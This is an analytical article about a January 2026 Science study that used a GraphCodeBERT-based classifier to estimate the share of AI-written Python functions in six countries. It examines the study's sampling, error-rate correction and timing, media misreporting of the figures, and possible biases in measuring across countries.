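# AI-written code in six countries: the differences found by the January 2026 Science study

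## The study and the question it set out to answer

Generative AI is software that produces text or code on request. Programmers use it through chat services such as ChatGPT, or through assistants such as GitHub Copilot that work inside their code editors. Both run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on very large amounts of text and code. It is hard to tell how much of the world's new code comes from these tools, because AI-written code, once saved, looks much like any other code.

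In *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues set out to measure how much code AI writes. They trained a classifier (a model that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code) and ran it on code from the United States, Germany, France, India, Russia and China. They estimated that at the end of 2024, AI wrote 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States and 12% in China, with the other four countries in between.

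The Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna research institute where all four authors hold posts, announced the result under the title *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. The title is broader than the evidence, because the 29% figure covers only one country and one programming language. It also comes from projects that anyone can read online, so it excludes companies' private code.

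### Commits, functions and AI tools

GitHub is the largest website where programmers store code and work on it together. Many of its projects are open source, meaning the owners publish the code and let others reuse it. Programmers save their work to a project in commits. According to GitHub's documentation page *Commits*, each commit has a unique ID that identifies the changes, who made them and when. A researcher can therefore reconstruct, years later, who changed which lines on which day. These details don't show whether that person typed the lines or took them from ChatGPT.

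Daniotti and colleagues measure AI-written code by counting functions rather than commits. A commit can be anything from a corrected typo to a thousand new lines, which makes it a poor unit for counting. A function is a block of code that does one task, such as averaging a list of prices. They chose functions because they are small and self-contained, yet have enough substance to be worth classifying. They include functions that a developer created or substantially changed.

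The study covered only Python, one of the most widely used programming languages. Python makes up about 17% of the code on GitHub, according to an estimate the researchers cite. They acknowledge that programmers working in other languages may have adopted AI differently.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, distinguishes three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete proposes the next lines while the programmer types. Interactive coding agents edit a project in a back-and-forth with the programmer, and autonomous coding agents carry out a whole task with little supervision. The *Science* study covers 2019 to 2024, so the AI-written code in it mostly came from autocomplete or was copied from chat windows.

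### A share of code, not a share of people

Most statistics on the spread of AI are adoption rates, which give the percentage of people or firms that use it at all. The *Science* study instead measures the percentage of new functions that AI wrote (the AI share). The two measures can differ widely and can even rank countries in opposite orders.

Two imaginary countries each have ten programmers, who each write ten functions a month. In the first, eight programmers use AI, but only for one function each, so the adoption rate is 80% and the AI share is 8%. In the second, only three programmers use AI, but they use it for every function, so the adoption rate and the AI share are both 30%. The first country would be far ahead in a survey of whether programmers use AI, but far behind in a count of AI-written functions.

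Daniotti and colleagues call their measure an "adoption rate", which is easy to misread. Their 29% does not mean that 29% of American programmers use AI. The number who had at least tried it by the end of 2024 could be much higher without changing the estimate.

The study's classifier was designed to identify code that a developer wrote "with substantial AI assistance", so "AI-written" code can include a function that a person asked for, read through and fixed by a line or two before saving it.

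### Why the authors did not rely on self-reports

Simone Daniotti, the lead author, is a researcher at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. The study was part of his doctoral research at the Complexity Science Hub, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Johannes Wachs teaches at Corvinus University of Budapest. Xiangnan Feng works at the Hub, and Frank Neffke leads its research group on how economies transform. Neffke is also a professor at the Interdisciplinary Transformation University in Linz, Austria. Austrian and Hungarian research funds paid for the work, and the authors declare no competing interests, whereas much of the other data on AI use comes from the companies that sell it.

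Daniotti and colleagues call surveys a valuable resource for learning who uses AI, but they see several problems with them. Many surveys cover a single country. Where researchers have compared countries, the national surveys weighted their samples differently and covered different periods, so part of any gap between two countries may come from the surveys themselves. People may also under-report their use of AI, especially at work, because they expect colleagues or managers to think less of them. Daniotti and colleagues do not go this far, but it follows that if this embarrassment is stronger in one country than in another, surveys would show a gap between the two even if people in both used AI equally.

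Experiments have a different weakness. In a typical trial, researchers give some programmers access to an AI tool and compare their work with that of programmers without access. This is a good way to measure the effect of access, but researchers usually count everyone who has it as a user, whether they relied on the tool all day or opened it once. Surveys and experiments also tend to follow people for a short time, which makes it hard to see how use builds up.

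Commit data avoids much of this. Each commit has a date, so researchers can follow the same country from before the first AI coding assistants through the end of 2024, without relying on developers to remember or admit using AI. Researchers can also apply one classifier to every country instead of reconciling six questionnaires, but the comparison depends on whether that classifier is equally accurate on code from all six.

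The authors wanted to compare countries, but also to find out whether AI use could be measured directly, which kinds of programmers use AI most, and how it affects the amount and type of code they produce. The sample reflects these aims. It contains 100,097 developers in the United States but only 2,000 per year from each of the other five countries, for a total of 60,000 from those five. All the productivity findings are based on the US developers alone.

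### The choice of countries

Daniotti and colleagues describe the other five as "major countries in software development". In the main text they give no further criterion, such as a minimum number of developers or a ranking by output. The choice makes sense for a first comparison because the five include the world's two most populous countries, two big European economies and two countries where American AI companies do not offer their services.

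The study covers no country in Africa or Latin America and no low-income economy. Britain and Japan are also missing. Some of the absent countries are among those where GitHub is growing fastest. *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends*, an article on the open-source software news site It's FOSS, reports that Brazil and Indonesia, like India, more than quadrupled their developer numbers in five years, while Japan more than tripled its number.

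The study compares the United States with only five other countries. A smaller, richer country may well have had a higher AI share in 2024, and the study could not have detected it. The six figures also cannot show how far poor countries trail rich ones, although the authors cite that kind of inequality as a reason the subject matters. They acknowledge this limitation and call for work on countries at different income levels.

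### What "currently" means

*Who is using AI to code?* first appeared in June 2025 as a preprint, a paper that a journal has not yet reviewed. The authors submitted the article to *Science* on 19 June and revised the preprint in November. *Science* accepted the article on 29 December and published it online on 22 January 2026 and in print on 19 February.

The study was published in January 2026, but its data cover commits from the beginning of 2019 to the end of 2024. A reader of the abstract could easily miss this, because it says that AI "currently" writes an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States. The first preprint, by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), was clearer and opened the same sentence with "By December 2024". In their replication files, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the phrase had become "Today". The Complexity Science Hub dates the figures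 to the end of 2024 in some places and to "early 2025" in others.

The "current" figure was thus about thirteen months old when it came out, a long time for this technology. The title of GitHub's yearly report, *Octoverse* (2026), refers to the new highs that commits reached as developers built with agents. EconoTimes (2026), citing GitHub's figures, reported that more than 40% of pull requests (requests to merge changes into a project) on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. These percentages count pull requests rather than functions, so they aren't directly comparable with the 29%, but they do show that the study describes an earlier stage in the use of AI for coding.

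Other numbers changed between the versions, which explains some of the conflicting figures in circulation. Daniotti and colleagues reported 200,000 developers and 80 million commits in the first preprint, but 160,097 developers and a little over 30 million commits in *Science*. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026) reports around 170,000 developers. The main result, the AI-written share of American code, changed only slightly, from 30.1% to 29%.

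### The other findings and the Perspective

Most of the press coverage from the researchers' institutions was about productivity. In the United States, a developer who goes from no AI to the national average of 29% makes about 3.6% more commits per quarter. The gain comes entirely from experienced developers, whose commits rise by 6.2%, while there is no statistically significant effect among beginners. Yet beginners use AI more, for 37% of their functions against 27% among the most experienced. Men and women appear to use it equally, though gender was inferred from first names.

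In the first preprint, the researchers expected that heavier use of AI by less experienced programmers would, other things equal, narrow the productivity gap between junior and senior workers. But in *Science* they warn that AI may widen it.

This is also the subject of a Perspective, a short commentary that *Science* commissioned from outside researchers to accompany the study by Daniotti and colleagues. Lingfei Wu of the University of Pittsburgh and Bogdan Vasilescu of Carnegie Mellon University start from a disagreement about what productivity is. If it means producing more text or more lines of code, AI should help novices most, because it makes that easier. But if productivity means producing things with market value, AI should favor people who already know enough to tell good output from bad.

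Wu and Vasilescu think the new results fit the second view, and they propose that AI helps only people above some minimum level of expertise. Below that level, the extra code takes up the time it was supposed to save, because someone still has to read, correct and maintain it. They describe two skills that put a developer above the minimum, evaluation and delegation. Junior developers often keep AI-written code if it runs and return to it only when something breaks, whereas experienced developers can often predict that it will fail. Delegation means knowing which work to hand over and how closely to check it, which senior developers have practiced for years with their colleagues.

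The threshold is an interpretation that the study does not test. Commit counts do not show whether beginners gained nothing because of poor judgment or for another reason, such as spending the saved time on something else. Wu and Vasilescu note that measuring productivity from public GitHub data depends on many assumptions, and they leave open whether the finding extends to the software that companies run in production. They do not discuss the differences between countries. They give the AI share as roughly one-third of Python functions without adding that this is the American figure, and that the share was less than a quarter in the other five countries.

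## How commits became a national percentage

To turn commits into a figure like 29%, Daniotti and colleagues first had to decide whose code to collect and which country each developer belonged to. Then they needed a classifier to recognize AI-written functions and a way to correct for its mistakes.

The *Science* article covers these steps briefly and leaves the details to a supplement. A revised version of the preprint gives many of these details, including the size of the training set, the classifier's settings and the correction formula. The preprint and the article have the same basic design, but the authors changed the sample size before publication and may have changed other things, so a detail that appears only in the preprint might not match the final analysis.

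### Whose code the study counts

The researchers collected every commit that the 100,097 US developers made to open-source Python projects from 2019 to 2024. For each of the other five countries, they picked 2,000 developers per year at random, or 12,000 over the six years. In the preprint, they explain that they sampled to save on computing costs.

The "full population" of US-based users that Daniotti and colleagues describe doesn't include every American on GitHub. In the preprint, they started with about 300,000 users who gave a US location, and about 100,000 remained in the productivity analysis. Presumably many of the others had no usable Python functions.

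Each function counts toward its author's country, so an American who works on a German project adds to the US figure. The AI share is an average over functions, so someone who wrote 500 functions counts a hundred times as much as someone who wrote five. This hardly matters among 100,097 developers, but a few very prolific people could shift the result in a sample of 2,000.

A random sample of 2,000 developers would be plenty if everyone wrote the same amount of code. If a country's true AI share were 20%, the 95% margin of error would be just under two percentage points, even in the worst case for sampling, where each developer uses AI for either every function or none. The real margin depends on how unevenly the functions are spread across developers. The study's replication files include a standard error for each country and year. However, the file of individual functions from the five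 countries has no column for the developer, so outsiders can't use it to check how much a few developers affect the estimates.

In the files, the American functions have exact dates, but those from the other countries have only a year, and the estimates for whole countries are yearly too. Daniotti and colleagues describe all six results as the situation at the end of 2024. But if the other countries' final figures average over all of 2024, while the American figure covers only the last few months, the comparison overstates the American lead, because AI use was still rising during the year.

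The sample shrank twice before publication, from 200,000 developers in the first preprint to about 170,000 in the revised preprint and 160,097 in *Science*. The five smaller samples totaled 70,000 developers in the revised preprint and 60,000 in *Science*. One extra year of sampling, at 2,000 developers in each of five countries, would account for exactly this difference. The main text gives no reason for the drop in commits from 80 million to 31 million.

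These changes barely affected the American AI share, but the estimated increase in commits went from 2.4% in the first preprint, as summarized in GitHub's *Q1 2025 Innovation Graph update*, to 3.6% in *Science*. So the AI share seems to depend less on the exact sample than the productivity estimate does, at least for the United States.

### Where developers live

GitHub profiles have an optional location field where users can type anything, from a full address to a joke. The researchers used these entries to assign developers to countries.

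To check the method, the researchers compared the number of users per country with counts based on IP addresses, which identify internet connections and roughly indicate their location. They report in the preprint that the two match closely. This is good evidence that the profiles aren't wildly wrong, but matching country totals don't confirm where each user lives. If a thousand people in India claimed to live in the United States and a thousand people in the United States claimed to live in India, the totals would still agree.

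Many people in China and Russia use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection appear to come from another country. For those two countries, a mismatch between IP addresses and profiles would not necessarily mean that the profiles were wrong.

The comparison also can't show whether people who state their location use AI as much as people who don't. If they use it more in every country, all six estimates are too high, but the ranking could still be right. A difference that was large in one country and small in another would be a bigger problem because it could distort the ranking. Moving between countries could also cause errors, since a developer who left Bangalore for Seattle in 2023 and updated their profile could count as American for the whole period.

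### Which functions count

The researchers next extracted functions from the commits. According to the preprint, a function counted only if a commit modified more than 80% of its lines, such as nine lines of a ten-line function. A new function always counted because all of its lines were new.

The 80% rule makes functions easier to classify. If half the lines in a function date from 2015 and the other half came from ChatGPT last week, neither "human" nor "AI" is a good label for it. Under the rule, most of a function's text comes from a single change.

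The study leaves out a lot of AI use. It does not count a two-line AI suggestion that a programmer accepts inside a long function. It also excludes code outside functions, such as settings files and short scripts that run from top to bottom. An old function copied into a new file, however, may appear to be newly written. The 29% is therefore a share of new and heavily rewritten functions, and the share of all changed lines could be higher or lower.

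The published analysis covers 5 million functions from 31 million commits, or about one function for every six commits, so most commits must have contributed nothing to the estimate.

### Examples for training the classifier

A classifier learns from examples with known answers, so Daniotti and colleagues needed some functions they knew people had written and others they knew AI had written. For the human examples, they used Python functions that developers put on GitHub in 2018, before AI models could write useful code.

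Python gains new features and programmers pick up new habits, so a classifier whose only human-written examples dated from 2018 might mistake newer code for AI-written code. The researchers therefore added human-written functions from later years. These come from the HumanEval datasets, collections of short programming exercises that AI developers use to test their models.

According to the preprint, there are 4,000 human-written functions in total. The original HumanEval has only 164 exercises, so the code from 2018 probably makes up most of them. The exercises are also small, tidy puzzles, unlike much of the code in real projects, so they may provide only limited protection against changes in style.

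To create the AI examples, the researchers used two LLMs in sequence. The first read a human-written function and described in English what it does, what input it takes and what output it returns. The second received only this description and wrote a new function from it. If the original calculated the average of a list of prices, the second model would receive a description of that calculation, but not the original variable names or arrangement of steps.

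This gave the researchers pairs of functions that do the same job. Without such pairs, the AI examples might have been mostly about websites and the human ones mostly about statistics, and the classifier could have scored well by learning to tell those subjects apart. Writing the AI version from a description kept it from resembling the original too closely. A model that simply rewrote the human code would probably have kept much of its structure.

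According to the preprint, the models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. Developers in 2024 also used models from other companies, including Chinese ones. In later tests, the classifier also detected code from newer models, including a Claude and a DeepSeek model, though somewhat less accurately.

The AI examples also contain less human work than most AI-written code in real projects. A model wrote each one from a full description of the task, and no person edited the result. This is close to asking ChatGPT for a function and pasting in the answer, and less like using autocomplete, where the programmer writes the first lines and the tool suggests the next few.

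### How the classifier judges a function

The classifier builds on GraphCodeBERT, a language model that other researchers had trained on large amounts of code. GraphCodeBERT turns a function into a long list of numbers that represents its content. It uses the text of the code, the comments and a map of how values pass from one variable to another. For example, if a line multiplies price by quantity to get a total, the map records that the total depends on price and quantity. Renaming the variables doesn't change the map.

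Daniotti and colleagues added a final layer that turns this list of numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. They trained the whole model on four-fifths of their examples and kept the rest for evaluation. According to the preprint, the model reads at most 512 tokens (short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket). That is enough for most functions, but the model classifies a very long one by its beginning.

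The classifier achieved a ROC AUC of 0.96 on examples outside the training set. This means that, given one AI-written function and one human-written function picked at random, it has a 96% chance of giving the AI-written one the higher score. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would have an AUC of 1.

The classifier's ROC AUC of 0.96 summarizes its performance over all possible cutoffs, where a cutoff is the score above which a function is labeled AI-written. Raising the cutoff from 0.5, for example, reduces the false positive rate, because fewer human-written functions exceed it, but also reduces the true positive rate. The ROC AUC doesn't give either rate at the cutoff the researchers used, and it doesn't mean that the classifier labels 96% of functions correctly.

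The published paper also reports an "Average Rate of True positives" of 0.95. This may not be the true positive rate, which is the fraction of AI-written functions that the classifier catches, because the preprint reports an average precision of 0.97 in the same place. Precision is the fraction of functions labeled as AI-written that really are. The main text doesn't give a false positive rate.

There are two reasons to treat these scores with some caution. According to the preprint, the researchers saved a version of the model after each round of training and kept the one that did best on the evaluation set. They probably calculated the final scores on the same set, which would make the classifier look slightly better than it is. The set was also fairly small. The estimate of how often the classifier wrongly flags human code may come from only about 800 functions, a fifth of 4,000.

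### Correcting the count

Even a good classifier makes errors, so simply counting the functions it flags gives the wrong percentage of AI-written code. A classifier with a false positive rate of 8% would flag 8% of the functions in a country with no AI-written code. It would also miss some functions that AI did write. The researchers correct for both kinds of error with a formula in the preprint.

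The functions that the classifier flags are partly AI-written functions that it caught and partly human-written functions that it flagged by mistake. As an equation, this is:

detected share = true positive rate × AI share + false positive rate × (1 − AI share)

Collecting the terms that contain the AI share gives:

detected share − false positive rate = AI share × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

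Dividing both sides by the last bracket leaves the AI share on its own:

**AI share = (detected share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)**

Suppose the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.08 (both invented for this example), and it flags 32% of the functions in one country. The AI share there is (0.32 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or about 29%. If the classifier flags 18% in a second country, the AI share there is (0.18 − 0.08) / (0.90 − 0.08), or about 12%.

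Counting functions gives the same result. Out of 1,000 functions in the first country, AI wrote 290 and people wrote 710. The classifier correctly flags 261 of the AI-written functions and wrongly flags about 57 of the human-written ones, so it labels about 318, or 32%, as AI-written. In the second country, it correctly flags 108 of 120 AI-written functions and wrongly flags about 70 of the 880 human-written ones, for a total of about 178, or 18%.

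The false alarms make up about 18% of the flagged functions in the first country but about 40% in the second. Raw counts would therefore inflate the share more for the country that uses AI less. In this example, the correction widens the gap between the countries from 14 percentage points to 17. The ratio changes even more, from about 1.8 for the detected shares to 2.4 for the AI shares.

The preprint also describes averaging the classifier's probabilities over functions, which differs slightly from counting the functions it flags. A function with a probability of 0.7 would then add 0.7 to the total instead of 1. The formula still works if the classifier's average probabilities for AI-written and for human-written functions replace the two error rates.

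For the productivity analysis, the researchers applied the same formula to individual developers, using groups of eight functions at a time. These estimates are much rougher than the national ones. With the invented rates above, a developer with no flagged functions out of eight would have an AI share of −10%, and one with all eight flagged would have 112%, both of which are impossible. Such errors largely cancel out when the researchers average over many thousands of functions, so a national figure can still be fairly precise.

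### One pair of error rates for six countries

The formula requires a true positive rate and a false positive rate, and Daniotti and colleagues appear to have used the same two rates for all six countries. In the preprint, they calculate both rates from the labeled examples, without separate values for each country, and say they use the resulting formula throughout the paper. They describe the 2018 functions as a random sample from GitHub and do not mention balancing the sample by country.

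In the replication files, *Data from*, the table of national estimates has columns for the country, the year, the corrected share and its standard error, but none for error rates. The file of labeled examples includes each function's code, its true label, the classifier's prediction and the programmer's experience, but not the programmer's country, so nobody could use it to calculate a separate false positive rate for Chinese or German code.

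The correction uses the same pair of rates for every country, so it subtracts the same number from each detected share and divides by the same number, which can't change the order of the countries. The ranking is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the classifier makes mistakes equally often on code from all six countries.

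## What the study found in each country, and how fast each changed

In the main text of their article, Daniotti and colleagues give figures for only four of the six countries, and Russia and China appear only as curves in a chart. The first preprint and the Complexity Science Hub's press release have figures for all six. In a short summary in the February issue of *Science*, Daniotti and colleagues give figures for three. The table shows the AI share at the end of 2024 from each version, in percent.

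| Country | First preprint | *Science*, main text | *Science*, summary | Press release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.1 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Germany | 24.3 | 23/24 | 24 | 23 |
| France | 23.2 | 23/24 | 23 | 24 |
| India | 21.6 | 20 | no figure | 20 |
| Russia | 15.4 | no figure | no figure | 15 |
| China | 11.7 | no figure | no figure | 12 |

### Which differences are large enough to matter

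Germany is at 24.3% and France at 23.2% in the preprint, which round to the 24% and 23% in the summary. France is ahead in the press release, and the main text has "23/24%" for the pair. Someone may have swapped the two numbers at some point. The order means little, because with samples of 2,000 developers a year, a one-point difference can easily arise by chance.

The three-point gap between Russia and China is less likely to be due to chance. If every developer wrote the same amount of code, chance would rarely produce a gap of much more than two points, but a few prolific developers could make a larger one possible, so China is probably last, though not certainly. India's place behind the two European countries is about as secure. It trails them by three or four points in the published figures, but it trailed France by only 1.6 points in the preprint.

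Chance can't plausibly explain the largest gaps. The United States led China by 18.4 percentage points in the preprint and by 17 in the published figures. Even India, the lowest of the middle three countries, was five points above Russia.

Daniotti and colleagues note that the American figure of 29% is close to the shares that Microsoft and Amazon have claimed for their own coding. This makes the American level more believable, but they offer no such comparison for the other five countries, so it does little to confirm the gaps between countries.

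### The paths from 2019 to 2024

The share of American code written with AI was still near zero in 2020, when few programmers had access to an AI tool that could write useful code. It rose abruptly around the preview release of GitHub Copilot in June 2021, the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the arrival of GPT-4 and similar models in 2023. Frank Neffke, a co-author of the study, puts the share at around 5% in 2022 and nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024.

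After Copilot had been available for about a year, AI wrote only about 5% of new functions in the United States. More than four-fifths of the rise to 29% came later, once programmers had ChatGPT and better models.

For the other countries, the study describes the changes mostly in words. France and Germany followed the United States early. India lagged at first, then rose quickly from 2023 onward. Russia and China, where major American providers block access, rose more slowly.

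The American figure for 2022 puts rough limits on how fast the others can have grown. The authors write that the United States took an early lead and has kept it ever since, so no other country can have been much above 5% in 2022. The published figures then imply these increases by 2024:

- 24 points in the United States
- between 18 and 24 points in France and Germany
- between 15 and 20 points in India
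- between 10 and 15 points in Russia
- between 7 and 12 points in China

The lower number applies if the country was already level with the United States in 2022, and the higher one if it started from zero. China's AI share therefore at least doubled in about two years, so its growth was slow only by comparison.

### Last quarter or whole year

These comparisons assume that all six final figures describe the same period, which they may not. Neffke says the American figure is for the last quarter of 2024. The American curve must have more than one point per year, because yearly data could not show separate jumps for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out less than four months apart.

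The other five figures are probably averages over all of 2024, since the replication files give only the year for those countries' functions. This mismatch would make the American lead look larger than it was.

How much the American lead is overstated depends on how fast AI use was growing. The middle of the last quarter is mid-November, about four and a half months after the middle of the year. If the American share was rising by 10 points a year, roughly its average pace since 2022, it would have averaged about 25% over 2024, compared with 29% in the last quarter. The lead over France and Germany would then shrink from five or six points to one or two, and the lead over China from 17 points to 13.

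But growth may have slowed by 2024, since much of the rise followed the releases of late 2022 and 2023. If the American share was rising by only five percentage points a year, its 2024 average would be about 27%, and the mismatch would account for two points of each gap.

The estimates of American AI use by experience level support the smaller correction. They also cover 2024, and the lowest is 27%, for the most experienced developers, so the American average for that year should be at least 27%. This is only a rough check, because the estimates by experience appear to weight each developer equally, while the national share weights each function equally.

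The alternative is to keep the American figure and estimate the other countries' shares in mid-November. This matters most for India, whose share was rising fast. If it rose in a straight line from zero at the start of 2023, an average of 20% over 2024 would mean about 25% by mid-November. That would cut the American lead over India from nine points to four. The same calculation raises China's share from 12% to 15%, still about half the American level.

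Timing could therefore explain much of the US lead over France, Germany and India, but only a small part of its lead over Russia and China.

### Who was "catching up fast"

Neffke described India as "catching up fast" in the press release. ITPro brought the phrase to a wider audience with its news article *AI coding is taking off in the US*, which used it in the headline.

The claim in the *Science* article is sometimes broader. The authors write that "other major countries are quickly catching up" just after a sentence about China and Russia, so "other" presumably means France, Germany and India. They call the American lead "shrinking" in the abstract but "clear and sustained" elsewhere. These statements can all be true, because there is more than one way to measure a lead.

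A country can catch up with another in relative terms while falling further behind in percentage points. Suppose the AI share in 2022 was 5% in the United States and 1% in India (the Indian figure is invented). The American share would have been five times India's, with a gap of four points. The published shares for 2024 are 29% and 20%, so the American share was only about 1.5 times India's, but the gap had grown to nine points.

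The invented starting figure doesn't affect the second conclusion. The United States was at 5% in 2022, so no country could trail it by more than five points. By the end of 2024, the published gaps were nine points for India, 14 for Russia and 17 for China, so at face value all three had fallen further behind in percentage points. This holds for Russia and China even after a generous correction for timing, but that correction cuts India's gap to four points, which could be larger or smaller than its gap in 2022.

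The gap with India may also have widened in 2023 and then narrowed in 2024. That would fit the study's description of a late start followed by a quick rise, and India would then have been "catching up fast" in percentage points too, at least in the final year.

A shrinking ratio is weak evidence of catching up, though, because the ratio can shrink while the follower stays the same number of years behind. For example, a leader's AI share might be 5%, 15% and 25% in three successive years, with a follower reaching each level exactly one year later. The leader's share would be three times the follower's in the second year (15% against 5%) but only about 1.7 times in the third (25% against 15%).

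It is therefore useful to estimate how long ago the United States was at each country's level, since a delay in months is easier to picture than a ratio of 2.4. If the American share rose in a straight line from 5% in mid-2022 to 29% in mid-November 2024, it passed 12% around March 2023, 15% around the middle of that year and 20% near its end. By this estimate, China was about 20 months behind the United States at the end of 2024, Russia about 16, India about 11, and France and Germany about six. If the other countries' figures are averages for 2024, each delay is four or five months shorter. These numbers are rough because the actual American increase included jumps.

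India also has the best claim to have caught up in this sense. It started late but came within a year of the United States, and perhaps within about six months. The data to the end of 2024 show little sign of China and Russia catching up, except when the gap is measured as a ratio.

### Errors in the coverage

The student news site TUN repeated the Complexity Science Hub's mistaken date of "early 2025". Its article *AI Now Writes Nearly One-Third of New Code, Global Study Finds* puts the American share at nearly 30% in the last quarter of 2024, then reports that it "had climbed to 29%" by early 2025.

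The confusion may come from the press release, in which Johannes Wachs, another co-author, describes the advances of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as "released after our data ends in early 2025". DeepSeek released its best-known model in January 2025, so Wachs may have meant that the release was in early 2025, not that the data ended then. ITPro gives the correct date for the 29% figure but prints the quotation without explaining it.

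"A third" is another common exaggeration of the American figure of 29%. The four-point difference is nearly as large as the published American lead over France. A bigger problem is that many headlines omit the country. *AI is already writing nearly a third of all new software code*, in the audiovisual trade magazine Inavate, applies the American result to all software, and TUN's headline adds the word "global". The simple average of the six national figures is only about 20% of functions. *AI Writes Nearly One-Third of New Software Code*, from Neffke's university, IT:U, also omits the country from its headline but identifies it in the text as the United States.

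ITPro also describes American programmers as the most likely to use AI, followed by "France at 24%", but these figures are shares of code, not of programmers.

Masiero was more careful in *AI in software dev*, an article for the German technology site Heise. He correctly gives the period as early 2019 to the end of 2024 and specifies Python. But he mistakenly gives the number of code blocks analyzed as more than 30 million, which is the number of commits. The classifier judged about 5 million functions taken from those commits.

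### What the gap would mean for output

The study's estimate for US developers, 3.6% more commits at a 29% share, gives some idea of what these gaps might be worth. It works out at about 0.12% more commits for each percentage point of AI share. If the same relationship held elsewhere, the increase would be about:

- 3% in France and Germany
- 2.5% in India
- 1.9% in Russia
- 1.5% in China

A developer who would make 100 commits in a quarter without AI would make 103 to 104 at the American share of AI-written code, and 101 to 102 at the Chinese share. The 17-point gap between the two shares would mean a difference of only about two commits per quarter.

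This is only an illustration, because the estimate is based entirely on American developers. Only the experienced ones gained, by 6.2%. If the same pattern held at China's 12% share, the increase would be about 2.6% if every developer were experienced and zero if all were beginners. The true figure for any country would depend on its mix of developers, which may be quite different from the American one.

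The American estimate may be too low. Daniotti and colleagues note that errors in measuring each developer's AI use tend to hide part of the effect, and their estimate grows substantially when they correct for this. They also averaged the results of other researchers' experiments, which mostly measured how quickly programmers finished tasks, and got a productivity gain of between 6.0% and 15.7% when AI writes 29% of the code. Scaled down to a 12% share, the gain would be between 2.5% and 6.5%, and the gap between the United States and China would be between 3.5 and about 9 percentage points instead of two.

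The calculation also assumes that each extra percentage point of AI share adds the same amount, whichever tools people use. The researchers looked for thresholds in the American data and found little sign of them. But a programmer in China who used a weaker model, or reached ChatGPT through an unreliable connection, might get less from each AI-written function than an American would.

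## Whether the measurement itself could produce the gaps

The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the preprint's abstract in a June 2025 Marginal Revolution post, *Who is using AI and how much?*, and commented only that he was surprised China did not do better. China has many programmers and several strong AI companies, so an AI share of 12% does look low. The true share may have been that low, or the method may have underestimated it. The classifier may miss AI-written code more often in some countries than in others, and the GitHub users in a sample may not resemble their country's other programmers.

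The same doubts apply to the other countries, but an error that could explain Germany's gap with the United States may be far too small to explain China's.

### Code from unfamiliar AI models

Daniotti and colleagues trained the classifier on code from three OpenAI models. OpenAI blocks access from China and Russia, so developers there had more reason to use other companies' models. If code from those models looks different, the classifier will miss more of it and underestimate the share of AI-written code there. The same could happen elsewhere, since a French programmer might have used a model from the French company Mistral, and an American might have used Claude.

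In the invented example for the correction formula, a detected share of 18% in the country with less AI use meant an AI share of 12%. If the classifier caught only 60% of that country's AI-written functions instead of 90%, the same 18% would mean an AI share of (0.18 − 0.08) / (0.60 − 0.08), or about 19%. The other country's AI share was 29%, so the gap would shrink from 17 percentage points to 10. It would close completely if the classifier caught only about 42% of the AI-written functions in the country with less AI use.

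This calculation can also be done without inventing error rates. Suppose the classifier flags part of a country's AI-written code no more often than human code, because it looks human. The formula then counts that part as human, and the estimate covers only the rest. For China to have a true share of 29% but an estimate of 12%, the classifier would have to miss 17 of every 29 AI-written functions in this way. The table shows how much AI-written code it would have to miss in each country to explain the whole gap, on top of anything it misses in American code.

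| Country | Published AI share | Invisible part of AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 23–24% | 17–21% |
| India | 20% | 31% |
| Russia | 15% | 48% |
| China | 12% | 59% |

The classifier could plausibly miss about a fifth of the AI-written code in France and Germany, which would be enough to produce their gaps. To produce China's gap, it would have to miss well over half.

Daniotti and colleagues tested the classifier on code from newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, according to the replication files, *Data from*) and on code from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They report that it still identified AI-written code, though with "somewhat lower accuracy", and that it improved when they retrained it on code from the newer models.

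The DeepSeek test matters most for China, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company. The main text gives no separate score for DeepSeek's code, but a classifier that is only somewhat less accurate on that code could hardly miss 59% of it. If the true positive rate fell from 0.90 to 0.80, the estimate in the example would rise only from 12% to 14%.

None of the tests in the files seems to cover a Chinese model answering a real request in Chinese, so some doubt remains. DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December 2024, too late for the model to have written much of the code in the study. Chinese developers must have used earlier models, whose code may be easier or harder to recognize. The WildChat conversations test the classifier on realistic requests but not on unfamiliar models, because they were with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which both supplied training examples.

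The researchers could settle much of this by running the retrained classifier on all six countries. If China's share stayed near 12%, the choice of training models would matter little. The main text gives no national estimates from the retrained classifier.

Some models' code is also easier to detect than others'. *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, 2024) compared code from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS, adding the newer models in a later revision. The study started from 14,485 human-written Python functions and 11,913 classes, which group related functions. GPT-3.5 was the exception among the four, because its individual functions were especially easy to detect.

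A version of GPT-3.5 supplied some of the examples for the *Science* study, so the classifier's scores may be high partly because that model's code is easier to detect. By 2024 many programmers had switched to newer models. If Americans switched sooner because they had the widest choice, the classifier would miss more of their AI-written code, and the true American lead would be larger than the published one.

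### Differences in coding style

Code can differ between countries for reasons unrelated to the AI model. The classifier uses comments, the notes programmers write in their code for human readers. Some Chinese and Russian programmers write these in their own language. The AI examples in the training data came from English descriptions, so they presumably have English comments.

An AI-written function with Chinese comments might look less like the AI examples, so the classifier would miss it more often. Human-written functions with Chinese comments might look especially human, which would lower the false positive rate. Both effects would reduce China's measured AI share. The article's main text does not discuss comments in languages other than English.

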